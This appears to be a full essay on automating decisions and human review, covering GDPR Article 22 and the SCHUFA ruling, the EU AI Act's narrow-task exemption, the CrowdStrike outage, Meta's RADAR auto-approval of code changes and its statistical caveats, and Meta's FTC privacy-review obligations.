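The gap in the last row was not statistically significant, which suggests that prior authorization caused most of the drop in the other two rows. But the effect faded in the second quarter, and Neprash and Barnett could not determine whether the missing procedures would have been wasteful. Some of the early drop may also have come from the backlog. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against an attempt to repeal the pilot, but Congress could still stop it when the current funding law expires on December 11.

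### When a score counts as a decision

Unlike the US rules, which apply to one industry, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions about people in almost any field. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

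Organizations could try to get around the word "solely" by adding a signature and calling the decision human. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018, which require the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. By that standard, denials that a doctor signs at 50 a minute would probably still count as solely automated.

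In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives banks a score predicting whether a person will repay a loan. An applicant whom a bank had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms, withheld the details as trade secrets, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the applicant could not have learned the reasons from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain a decision it had not made, and the bank did not know how the score was calculated.

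The Court did not specify how much reliance is too much. A bank that refuses 99% of applicants with poor scores clearly relies on the score, but at 70% the answer would depend on why its staff made exceptions. A bank that wants to show that its employees make the decisions would need records of what they considered besides the score.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. That proposal is separate from the changes to the AI Act.

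### The AI Act's exemption for narrow tasks

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems by their intended use. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. The provider of a listed system, usually the company that develops it, must meet requirements including risk management, documentation and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it meets at least one of four conditions and poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions.

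1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data or finding duplicate applications.
2. It improves the result of something a person has already completed, such as the wording of a document.
3. It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. It could, for instance, flag a teacher whose grades depart from that teacher's usual pattern.
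4. It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

None of this applies if a system on the list profiles people. Such a system is always high-risk. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work, their health or their finances.

The provider decides whether its system is high-risk. It must document its reasons before selling the system or putting it into use, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains, and national authorities can challenge the result. This is quicker than asking a regulator to approve every program that tidies up CVs, and the provider knows the system best. But the company making the first decision also saves money if it concludes that the system is not high-risk.

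The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned (European Parliament Research's *AI Act*), so providers have not yet had to rely on the exemption to avoid them.

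In May the European Commission also published draft guidance on the exemption, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High Risk Guidelines*. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they will probably influence national authorities.

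The Commission reads the exemption narrowly in its draft. It says human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). A provider can cite the human role as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, but adding a person at the end does not make a high-risk system exempt. Splitting the system into small, harmless-looking parts does not make it exempt either. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that the exemption applies to none of the parts if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone. Freshfields, another law firm, notes an exception for parts that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

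However, the Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their output, a limit the GDPR does not have. A fixed list like the one ProPublica described at Cigna might therefore fall outside the Act.

### An example: sorting job applications

Suppose a company receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs and buys software to sort them. Annex III covers systems intended to analyze and filter job applications, so the software is high-risk unless the exemption applies. Whether the exemption applies depends on what "sorting" means.

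| What the software does | Argument for the exemption | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Copies each CV into a standard form | Turning free text into structured data is a narrow procedural task | If it misreads a foreign degree, the applicant may look unqualified |
| Files applications by the job named in them | It only puts documents into set categories | It has to judge suitability if an applicant names no job |
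| Labels applicants "experienced" or "less experienced" | It also puts documents into set categories | The label evaluates the applicant, which may be profiling |
| Ranks applicants by how well they are likely to perform | It prepares the ground for a recruiter's decision | Predicting performance at work is profiling, so the system is high-risk |

The first two functions probably qualify and the last does not. The third is the most disputable. Its provider could argue that the software only adds up years of employment, as a clerk would. But someone has to decide whether to count freelance work, a job in a related field, or five years at half time. The more of these decisions the software makes, the more it evaluates the applicant, even though it still outputs a single label.

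The label's effect also depends on how the employer uses it. Reading all 2,000 applications for three minutes each would take 100 hours. If the recruiters have only ten hours, they can read 200, and they will probably start with the "experienced" pile. The label would then determine the outcome for the other 1,800 applicants, who could argue, as in the SCHUFA case, that it was an automated decision. The provider might still have been right to classify its product as exempt if it sold the software to organize files for recruiters who would read every one. An employer that starts using the software in a new, high-risk way can become subject to the provider's duties, but it may not notice the change if it happens gradually as recruiters get busier.

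The Commission has tried to close part of this gap. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its advertising. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, points out that recruitment tools may also be high-risk if they materially influence a hiring decision, even when a person makes it. An employer could measure that influence by removing the labels from a random sample of applications and having recruiters read the whole sample. It could then compare the applicants they invite with those they would have invited from the "experienced" pile alone.

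## The CrowdStrike outage: updates treated as content instead of code

The security company CrowdStrike classified each update it sent to customers' computers as either code or content, and the category determined how much testing the update got and how fast it went out. On July 19, 2024, a content update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider's duties similarly depend on how it classifies its system.

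### Two kinds of update

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, protects computers against hackers. It installs a program called a sensor on each machine, which looks for signs of an attack and can block it. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe the whole machine and is harder for intruders to disable. But unlike most application crashes, a crash in the kernel can bring down the entire computer.

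CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The first was a new version of the sensor itself. CrowdStrike tested each version automatically and manually, installed it on its own computers, and released it to early adopters before offering it to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

The other kind of update was Rapid Response Content, files of rules for what the sensor should detect. A program called the Content Validator checked each file. CrowdStrike then sent it to all customers at once, and they could not delay it.

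The content category existed mainly for speed. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), a statement to Congress, CrowdStrike senior vice president Adam Meyers stressed that defenders have to act faster than attackers. At the hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), he added that threats sometimes change "minute by minute" and that the company released 10 to 12 content updates a day. If customers had to wait for a new sensor version each time, they would be exposed in the meantime.

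CrowdStrike also considered content safer because it was configuration data, not program code. The sensor's code contained templates for different kinds of detection, and a rule only filled in a template's fields.

The argument from speed is good for this category of update in general, but weaker for the July 19 file, which was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Delaying it by an hour or two would probably have done customers little harm.

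The argument from safety is weaker, because configuration determines which parts of a program run and with what inputs. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) examined a year of failure reports from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. The operators gave no cause for almost half of the outages, but configuration errors caused most of the rest. Cloud services differ from security software, but these figures suggest that "it isn't code" is a poor reason for lighter checks.

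### How the fault reached customers

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between 20 and 21.

1. On February 28, 2024, CrowdStrike released sensor version 7.11. It included a new template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
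2. Tests did not reveal the mismatch. Staff had chosen the test data by hand and put a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value.
3. The template passed a stress test on March 5. CrowdStrike released the first rule that used it the same day and three more in April. These also had a wildcard in the 21st field, and they worked.
4. On July 19, CrowdStrike prepared two more rules, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. The validator checked them against the definition, which allowed 21 fields, and passed both.
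5. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC. When a sensor applied the new rule, it tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. The code had no check to stop it from reading past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. That protected computers that came online afterwards but didn't repair those that had already crashed. At first, someone had to restart each of these by hand and delete the file. Airlines canceled flights, hospitals canceled operations and some emergency call centers lost their systems. The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many belonged to organizations that run critical services. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the losses at $5.4 billion.

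The new rule matched the definition that the validator checked it against, but that definition was wrong about the sensor. CrowdStrike could have found the fault by loading the file into a real sensor. The Stack, a technology news site, criticized the company for relying on a validator instead of testing updates on actual machines.

### What the earlier successes covered

CrowdStrike gave three reasons for its confidence in the July 19 rules: the stress test in March, the validator's checks, and the successful release of four earlier rules based on the same template. All four had a wildcard in the 21st field, so CrowdStrike had no experience with the input that caused the crash.

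It also had a much longer record with content updates in general. Meyers told the subcommittee that the validator had been in place for over a decade and that CrowdStrike had sent 10 to 12 updates every day since it began using them. Ten years at that pace would be about 40,000 updates, apparently without a comparable crash. Few organizations have a track record this long, but by the rule of three, 40,000 clean updates are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 in 13,000. At 11 updates a day, that would mean a worldwide crash roughly every three years.

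Even this calculation assumes that the next update resembles the previous ones. Checking each update for anything new would have been more useful. A simple program could have flagged that no earlier rule had used the 21st field, and held the file for further testing.

Representative Mark Green asked whether an AI or a person had decided to launch the update. Meyers answered that AI was not responsible and the release was part of a standard process, but did not name anyone who had made the decision. Meyers later said that staff had followed the process correctly. The release was thus mechanical in practice. CrowdStrike had in effect made the decision years earlier, when it chose to send content to everyone as soon as the validator passed it.

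Critics blame production pressure. Nearly two dozen former employees told the news site Semafor that CrowdStrike put speed ahead of quality. The company denied to Congress that poor quality control had caused the outage. Raghavan and Schneier (2024) argue more broadly in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* that companies give up resilience for expediency. Commercial haste is hard to separate from the legitimate need to keep up with attackers, but staged release was not a new idea. CrowdStrike already used it for code. Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the hearing that its competitor Symantec had started releasing updates incrementally after a faulty one crashed customers' computers in 2007.

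### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs to 21 and changed its process in several other ways. The table lists the measures from the company's root cause analysis and later ones from its *One Year Later* (2025).

| Change | Type |
|---|---|
| The tool that builds the sensor checks that each template has the right number of inputs | Better automatic check |
| The sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it | Better automatic check |
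| Tests use a specific value in every field, not only wildcards | Better automatic check |
| The validator rejects rules that use more fields than the sensor supplies | Better automatic check |
| CrowdStrike tests every new rule, not only the first one for each template | Better automatic check |
| Content goes to CrowdStrike's own machines first, then to early adopters, then to other customers | Slower release |
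| Customers choose when and where to install content, and can stay on one version | Human decision, returned to customers |
| Outside experts review the sensor's code and the release process | Human judgment about the process, not about each update |
| The sensor detects repeated crashes and switches the computer to a safe mode | Automatic recovery |

Any of the first five changes would probably have prevented this crash. Staged release is more useful against faults nobody has thought to check for. Meyers described this as treating content updates as code, and said it was not yet standard in the industry.

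Releasing an update remained a mechanical step after that reclassification. CrowdStrike describes its new staged release as automated and guided by "golden signals", key measures of how well systems are working. These are guardrail metrics, which must not worsen while the company pursues another goal, in this case fast protection. If computers in an early group start to crash, the update should go no further. None of the changes CrowdStrike has described requires an employee to read and approve each update, and the company still intends to release updates as often as threats demand.

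The decision that did return to people was how soon each machine should receive a new rule. Customers make that choice for their own machines, but they don't judge whether the rule is correct. A hospital could send new content to a few test computers immediately and delay it for the machines in its operating rooms. Meyers warned that machines will lack the latest protection while they wait, and said CrowdStrike cannot override a customer's choice even for an urgent threat. Leaving the timing to customers seems sensible, because a hospital knows much better than CrowdStrike what a crash in an operating room would mean. It will help less if most customers never change the default settings.

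### Whether a human reviewer would have caught the fault

Defenders of automated release can reply that a human reviewer would probably have missed the fault too. A reviewer who compared the new rule with the template's definition would have found 21 fields in both. The reviewer would also have needed to check the sensor's code to notice the mismatch. Canale identified the same kind of missing information in corporate approvals. With 10 to 12 updates a day, almost all of them harmless, reviewers could also have begun approving updates without really checking them. Staff had already missed a chance to find the fault when they tested the template by hand and chose the wildcard themselves.

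A good reviewer could have prevented the crash without understanding its cause. An experienced engineer might have noticed that the rule used a field for the first time and asked to try it on one computer. Delta Air Lines, which canceled 7,000 flights, argues in a lawsuit that testing the update on a single machine would have revealed the error. A Georgia judge allowed much of the suit to proceed in May 2025, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The court has not ruled on this claim, but CrowdStrike's own account supports it, because an affected sensor failed the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity.

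A company can require that test automatically for every update, so no person needs to order it each time. Human judgment would have been more useful when CrowdStrike decided how to treat content updates as a category. Asking what the worst possible content file could do to a computer would have given the company reason to release content in stages, as it already did with code.

### Limiting the damage instead of adding reviewers

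Staged release may prevent more crashes than another reviewer would. As a rough calculation, suppose a reviewer would catch half of all faults like this one. The other half would still reach every customer, so the expected number of crashed computers would fall by 50%. If the company instead sent each update to 1% of machines first and stopped if they crashed, a fault like the one in July would crash about 85,000 computers rather than 8.5 million, a reduction of 99%.

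The drawback is that everyone else waits longer for protection. An analysis published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, concludes that a short delay can improve reliability a lot, because severe faults usually appear within minutes. Subtler ones may take hours or longer.

Staged release only reveals faults that the first machines trigger. Sensor version 7.11 had gone through a staged release with the mismatch already in it. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes a similar failure at Google Cloud that year. Google had released new code region by region without trouble, because the faulty part didn't run until a later policy change activated it and caused widespread errors. A company therefore has to stage every change that can alter how its software behaves, including changes to settings and policies.

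Withdrawing a bad update quickly also helps less if the machines that received it can no longer start, a problem CrowdStrike's automatic recovery is meant to address. Microsoft has gone further by previewing a way to run security tools outside the kernel, according to OODA Loop, a technology and security publication. Meyers agreed that a crash outside the kernel would affect only the application, but argued that security software still needs the kernel to detect intruders and resist tampering.

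These measures do little about faults that cause no visible trouble. If a badly written rule made the sensor miss an attack, no computer would crash, and the update could pass through every stage with normal readings. A customer might learn of the error only after a break-in. To find such faults, CrowdStrike would have to test its rules against known attacks or have someone who understands the attack check what the rule detects. Companies that rely on staged release and fast rollback to protect AI-written software face the same problem, since a hidden security flaw may give them no reason to roll back an update.

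## Code review at Meta: letting a risk score decide which changes a person reads

CrowdStrike gave all its content updates the same light checks, regardless of what each one did. Meta estimates the risk of each code change and uses the estimate to decide whether an engineer has to read the change.

In code review, an engineer who has changed a program asks a colleague to read the change before merging it into the shared codebase. The colleague can approve it, ask for changes or reject it. Meta also runs automated tests, releases new code in stages and monitors it afterwards. If a merged change causes trouble, engineers can revert (undo) it.

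Meta argues that some of these reviews should be automated because people can no longer keep up. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that the amount of code per change rose by 105.9% in a year and the number of changes per developer by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the increase in the number of changes to AI agents. If both growth rates apply to the same work, each developer now submits about three times as much code as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling, although the paper doesn't give the figures. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

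This production pressure is unusual because Meta's own AI tools create much of the backlog. Meta could slow those tools down, and it does limit some of them. But it argues that low-risk changes compete with high-risk ones for reviewers' time, so people should concentrate on the changes where their judgment helps most. This is reasonable, though Adams and colleagues do not measure whether reviewers spend the time they save on riskier changes.

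### From code freezes to skipping review

Meta first used risk scores to block changes. It used to stop engineers from merging any code during busy periods such as the holiday shopping season, when an outage would affect more users and fewer engineers would be available to fix it. Engineers objected that this code freeze also stopped harmless changes, such as edits to internal tools.

Meta then asked experts in each area to list the parts of the codebase that were most dangerous to touch. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, tested these lists on past changes. The lists would have held back 27.3% of all changes and caught 38% of those that caused outages. A statistical model that held back the same number would have caught 60.8%. Like many of the formulas that Grove and Meehl studied, it relied on simple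 facts, such as whether a change touched a file involved in an earlier outage.

In the winter freeze that began in late 2023, the model held back only 16% of changes, and engineers could still merge some of those by giving a reason. Engineers merged 42% more changes overall than in the previous winter's freeze, yet outages fell by 52%. The researchers credit the model, but much else could have changed between the two winters.

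The next version was the Diff Risk Score, named after "diff", Meta's word for a code change. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained language models on past changes, labeled by whether they had caused a production incident, a severe fault that affects users. Unlike the statistical model then in use, a language model could read the code itself. When each model flagged the riskiest 10% of changes, the best language model caught 42.3% of those that had caused incidents, compared with 27.9% for the statistical model. Most warnings were still false alarms because incidents are so rare. Only 305 of the 181,052 changes in the test had caused one, so the best model flagged about 140 changes for each incident-causing change it caught.

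Meta soon found other uses for the score. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports 19 uses of its risk tools, including choosing reviewers and deciding which tests to run. During one event in 2024, the tools let engineers merge more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact". By 2026 there were about 20 uses, including waiving human review.

Errors in the risk score matter more when it determines whether a person reviews a change. In a code freeze, a low score only let a change go out on time, and a colleague would normally have reviewed it as well. If a low score also removes the review, there is one less chance to stop a dangerous change that was scored too low.

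Engineers also find the score hard to check. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) tried to help by highlighting the code that weighed most in the model's calculation. In tests on past outages, the top two blocks of code included the cause 53.85% of the time. But 48 of 55 responses from engineers were negative, and some complained that the tool highlighted test files or standard boilerplate. The sample was small and self-selected. A wrongly low score is harder to catch than a puzzling warning because it gives nobody a reason to look at the code again.

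### How RADAR decides

RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, can approve and merge changes without a human reviewer. It processes them in five steps:

1. RADAR sorts changes by whether a person or a bot wrote them, and sorts the bots by type.
2. It excludes some changes from automatic approval. These include changes to open-source code, to code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on financial reporting, and to anything that requires additional reviews.
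3. It compares the Diff Risk Score with a risk threshold.
4. A language model reads the change and looks for signs that it is safe or risky.
5. The system runs final automatic checks and merges the change if it passes. Bot changes first wait for a set period in which a person can still reject them.

The requirements depend on the source of the change. Meta expresses its thresholds as percentiles, so a threshold at the 5th percentile admits only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk scores.

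| Source of the change | What Meta checks about the source | Default risk threshold | Does a language model read each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that applies a fixed rule | Approval of the program itself | None | No |
| Program that uses AI to write its edits | Approval of the program's configuration | 20th percentile | Yes |
| AI agent following a "runbook" of standard instructions | Clean 60-day record for that runbook | 20th percentile, or 50th for runbooks on an approved list | Yes |
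| Person | Role, experience and on-call duty | 5th percentile | Yes |

The first row is the easiest to defend. If a program uses a fixed rule to rename a function in 3,000 files, it makes more sense to review the rule once than to read 3,000 identical edits.

The threshold is stricter for people than for AI agents, likely because a runbook covers a single kind of task, such as removing unused code. Its past changes are therefore some guide to its next one, while an engineer's next change may have little in common with the last.

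To qualify, a runbook must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and have had few of its changes reverted or rejected by people. It must also have merged a minimum number of changes, which Adams and colleagues do not specify. That minimum matters a great deal because only about two in a thousand changes at Meta cause an outage, according to Liu and colleagues. By the rule of three, a runbook would need about 1,500 merged changes without an incident before its record alone showed that it was safer than average.

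Daily caps limit the damage from a runbook that goes wrong. They range from 10 to 2,000 changes, with the highest limits for runbooks with good records. Meta also permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas.

The language model in step 4 sorts each edit within a change into predefined categories. Safe ones include formatting, comments, additional tests and the removal of unused code. Signs of risk include bugs, security vulnerabilities and large structural changes. The model approves a change only if every edit falls into a safe category and it rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. Adams and colleagues do not report how often the model is right when it rates its confidence at 8.

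The model also has to verify that a bot's change doesn't alter business logic that needs human judgment. The AI therefore decides which cases need a person, as with Doctronic's prescription renewals.

RADAR has two levels of approval for changes written by people. At the first level, the author can merge immediately and a colleague reviews the change later. Changes that also meet stricter criteria qualify for the second level and need no human review. Authors can still choose to wait for a reviewer.

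Each organization within Meta can set its own thresholds according to how much risk it will accept. One has relaxed its threshold for bots so far that the score effectively no longer screens their changes, leaving the decision to the language model and the other checks. The paper mentions no limit on how far an organization may relax its thresholds. This flexibility makes sense for a company whose products range from internal tools to payment systems, but it also lets a group with a long backlog loosen its own controls.

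### What Meta reports

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. At its peak it reviewed 25,000 a day. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased automation without making it less safe. Their figures don't establish either part of that claim, because they omit the approval rate under the old threshold and combine all the changes RADAR reviewed, before and after, into one revert rate and one incident rate. The combined rate could hide a rise in incidents under the looser threshold.

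The paper says RADAR reduces the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. The researchers may mean that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, in which case the reduction would be about 77%. They also report that changes spend 35% less time waiting for review and being reviewed. Both comparisons probably overstate RADAR's benefit somewhat, since it handles simpler changes that people might have approved quickly anyway.

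### How much of the safety record comes from selection

RADAR receives the changes that Meta expects to be safe, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. This is a selection effect, and the researchers' own numbers give an idea of its size. They illustrate the Diff Risk Score with a case in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose there are 100,000 changes and 200 of them cause incidents:

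| | Changes | Changes that cause incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 10,000 | 120 | 1.20% |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 80 | 0.09% |

The unflagged changes have about 1/13 of the incident rate of the flagged ones. The total number of incidents makes no difference to this ratio:

(0.4 / 0.9) ÷ (0.6 / 0.1) ≈ 0.074, or about 1/13

The calculation doesn't depend on who reviews the changes, so the gap would remain even if one person reviewed all 100,000 with equal care.

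RADAR's loosest standard threshold is the 50th percentile, so splitting changes into a riskier half and a safer half gives a closer comparison. By flagging the riskier half, the best model that Abreu and colleagues tested caught 88.5% of incident-causing changes. The safer half contained the other 11.5%, so its incident rate was about 1/8 of the riskier half's (0.115 / 0.885 ≈ 0.13). If Meta sent exactly the safer half to RADAR, and RADAR caught as many faults as people do, Meta would report an incident rate for RADAR's changes that was about 1/8 of the rate for the rest.

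RADAR's stricter thresholds and other filters could plausibly account for the remaining factor of about six between 1/8 and the reported 1/50. The filters exclude runbooks with recent incidents and favor edits that can hardly do harm. A change that only adds comments can never cause an incident, as Abreu and colleagues point out, so a large batch of such changes would cause no incidents even if nobody reviewed them. The language model may also catch faults that people would miss, but these figures don't distinguish that benefit from the effect of choosing low-risk changes.

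The calculation may also make the incident rate look lower. It counts incidents as a share of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not merge. If all the incidents came from the changes it did merge, the rate per merged change would still be only about 1/31 of the rate for other changes.

An earlier Meta study by Mockus and colleagues found that changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause outages. They did not conclude that reviewers cause outages. Engineers can often tell when a change is dangerous and ask more colleagues to look at it, but some of these changes still fail, which makes human review look worse than it is. Sorting changes by risk also distorts the RADAR comparison, where automated review looks better than it is because the safest changes are the ones that no person reviews.

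The results show that automatic approval has not let through a large number of incidents, and Meta could fairly point out that RADAR's whole purpose is to choose safe changes. But Meta also needs to know how many incidents human reviewers would have prevented among the same changes, and it can't learn that by comparing them with riskier ones.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, that the mix of changes may have shifted as the system expanded, and that other rules may have changed at the same time as the threshold. They also note that incidents and reverts do not capture every kind of harm. Engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, and it can be hard to tell which of several recent changes caused an incident. A security hole that no attacker has found yet would not appear in either count. They add that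 review spreads knowledge of the code. They consider the trade-off between this benefit and speed favorable for now, but say it may worsen as RADAR takes over more reviews.

### Whether a person would have caught the incidents

A footnote in the paper addresses this question more directly than the headline figures do. Experts examined all the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the footnote's wording is ambiguous. If they were right, human review of these changes would have delayed them without preventing any of the incidents.

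The paper does not give the number of incidents. If other changes cause incidents at a rate of two in a thousand, and these 535,290 changes did so at a fiftieth of that rate, they caused about 21. Even if people would have caught none of those 21, the share of such incidents they would catch in the long run could still be as high as about 14%, by the rule of three.

It is also unclear how the experts reached their verdict. Hindsight usually makes faults look more obvious than they were, so their conclusion may be stronger than it seems. But they were apparently judging their own company's system, and a reviewer can sometimes prevent an incident without finding the fault, as the CrowdStrike case suggests. Meta could check the verdict by giving the faulty changes, mixed with harmless ones, to reviewers who don't know which are which.

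The check apparently did not cover reverts, where RADAR's advantage is much smaller. RADAR's changes are reverted at a third of the usual rate, which may not be impressive because they are largely simple edits. Some reverts are only precautions, but the rest could show whether human reviewers would have noticed problems too minor to become incidents.

### What a randomized comparison would add

Meta could settle much of this by sending a random share of RADAR-approved changes to a human reviewer anyway. Both groups would then contain the same mix of easy and difficult changes, so any difference in incidents or reverts beyond chance would come from the human review.

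*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports an experiment at Meta on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. About half were randomly assigned an additional expert reviewer, and their authors saw a warning if they tried to merge without the expert's approval. These authors abandoned 13% more changes than those in the other group, and 9.56% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. The time from publishing a change to merging it, which served as a guardrail metric, rose by only 0.45%.

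The experiment shows that more human review can affect what happens to risky changes without adding much time. But the researchers measured comments, revisions and the risk score, and did not report whether incidents fell. Based on the figures in Abreu and colleagues, the riskiest 5% should have included about 140 changes that would normally cause incidents, which might have been enough to detect a large effect.

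A trial of RADAR would need far more changes, because its incidents are so rare. Suppose its approved changes cause 4 incidents per 100,000, and a human reviewer would prevent half of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need roughly

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)²

changes, where *a* and *b* are the two incident rates. With *a* = 0.00004 and *b* = 0.00002, *n* is about 1.2 million. Even if RADAR approved 15,000 changes every day, which is 60% of its peak volume, the trial would take about five months. Engineers would also have to read 1.2 million changes that RADAR was supposed to spare them.

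A smaller trial could measure reverts, which are probably much more common than incidents. It could also focus on the changes that Meta's looser threshold added, those between the 25th and 50th percentiles, because reviewers are more likely to find problems there than among the safest changes. Having people review even a few thousand randomly chosen changes that RADAR has approved would show how often they ask for corrections. If they almost never did, Meta would have a much stronger case for letting RADAR approve changes without human reviewers.

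### Beyond Meta

InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes a system modeled on Meta's RADAR that lets an AI reviewer approve changes from the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building AI systems. RADAR itself excludes open-source code.

Amazon's Prime Video is at an earlier stage than Meta. It blocks all software releases during major live events, such as American football games, much as Meta once did during the holidays. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, built a model to identify which changes need to wait. The model uses only features of the code change, such as its complexity and violations of coding style. The researchers left out information about individual developers, partly for privacy reasons, whereas Meta's statistical model had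 included the developer's experience.

The researchers tested the model on 2,980 past changes, of which 149 had caused incidents. It caught 78.8% of those, and 92.6% of its warnings were correct. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025, to judge the changes directly. Claude caught a similar share, but at most 15.7% of its warnings were correct. Newer models might do much better.

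Prime Video intends the model to flag risky changes for an engineer, who then makes the decision. This is more cautious than RADAR in one respect, because the model does not replace code review. But the engineer would look only at the flagged changes, and the model's most dangerous errors would be among the changes it cleared. In the test, it would have missed about 32 of the 149 changes that caused incidents and cleared about 2,850 changes, so roughly one in 90 cleared changes would have caused an incident. That is much better than the overall rate of one in 20, but if engineers released 90 cleared changes during a football game, they could still expect about one incident.

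The test may also overstate how well the model would work in practice. The researchers divided the changes at random, so the model could learn from later changes and predict earlier ones. Abreu and colleagues avoided this at Meta by training on older changes and testing on newer ones. As of July 2026, Prime Video had not tried its model during a live event. It planned to run the model in shadow mode first and then measure its effects in a controlled experiment.

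## Product risk reviews at Meta: automating privacy and safety assessments

RADAR estimates whether a code change will break something. Meta separately reviews products for harm they could do while working as designed, such as revealing a teenager's whereabouts to strangers. Employees carried out almost all of these privacy and safety reviews until 2025, when Meta began to automate most of them.

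### What the FTC order requires

In 2012 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order that required it to run a privacy program. The FTC later accused the company of violating the order, partly by misleading users about how much control they had over their data. Facebook paid $5 billion to settle the case and accepted a much more detailed order, the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020).

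Under the new order, Meta must conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. The review must cover the risks to users' information, the safeguards against those risks, and whether users get enough notice and, if necessary, give consent. Meta must record whether it approved the project, approved it with conditions or rejected it. If the project poses a material risk, Meta must also write a longer report that lists any known safeguards it decided not to use and explains why. The order's examples of material risk include completely new products, products directed to minors, and products that involve health, financial or biometric information.

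These provisions don't require a person to do the review. By contrast, Meta's monitoring of outside developers must include "ongoing manual reviews and automated scans". The order also requires Meta to adjust its program in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods" of controlling risk. Meta could cite both passages in defense of automation. However, an independent assessor must examine the program every two years for 20 years and test whether its safeguards work, without relying mainly on management's assurances.

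The order also covers only users' information. Meta's reviews of violent content, falsehoods and AI safety mostly fall outside it, so the company has more freedom to automate them.

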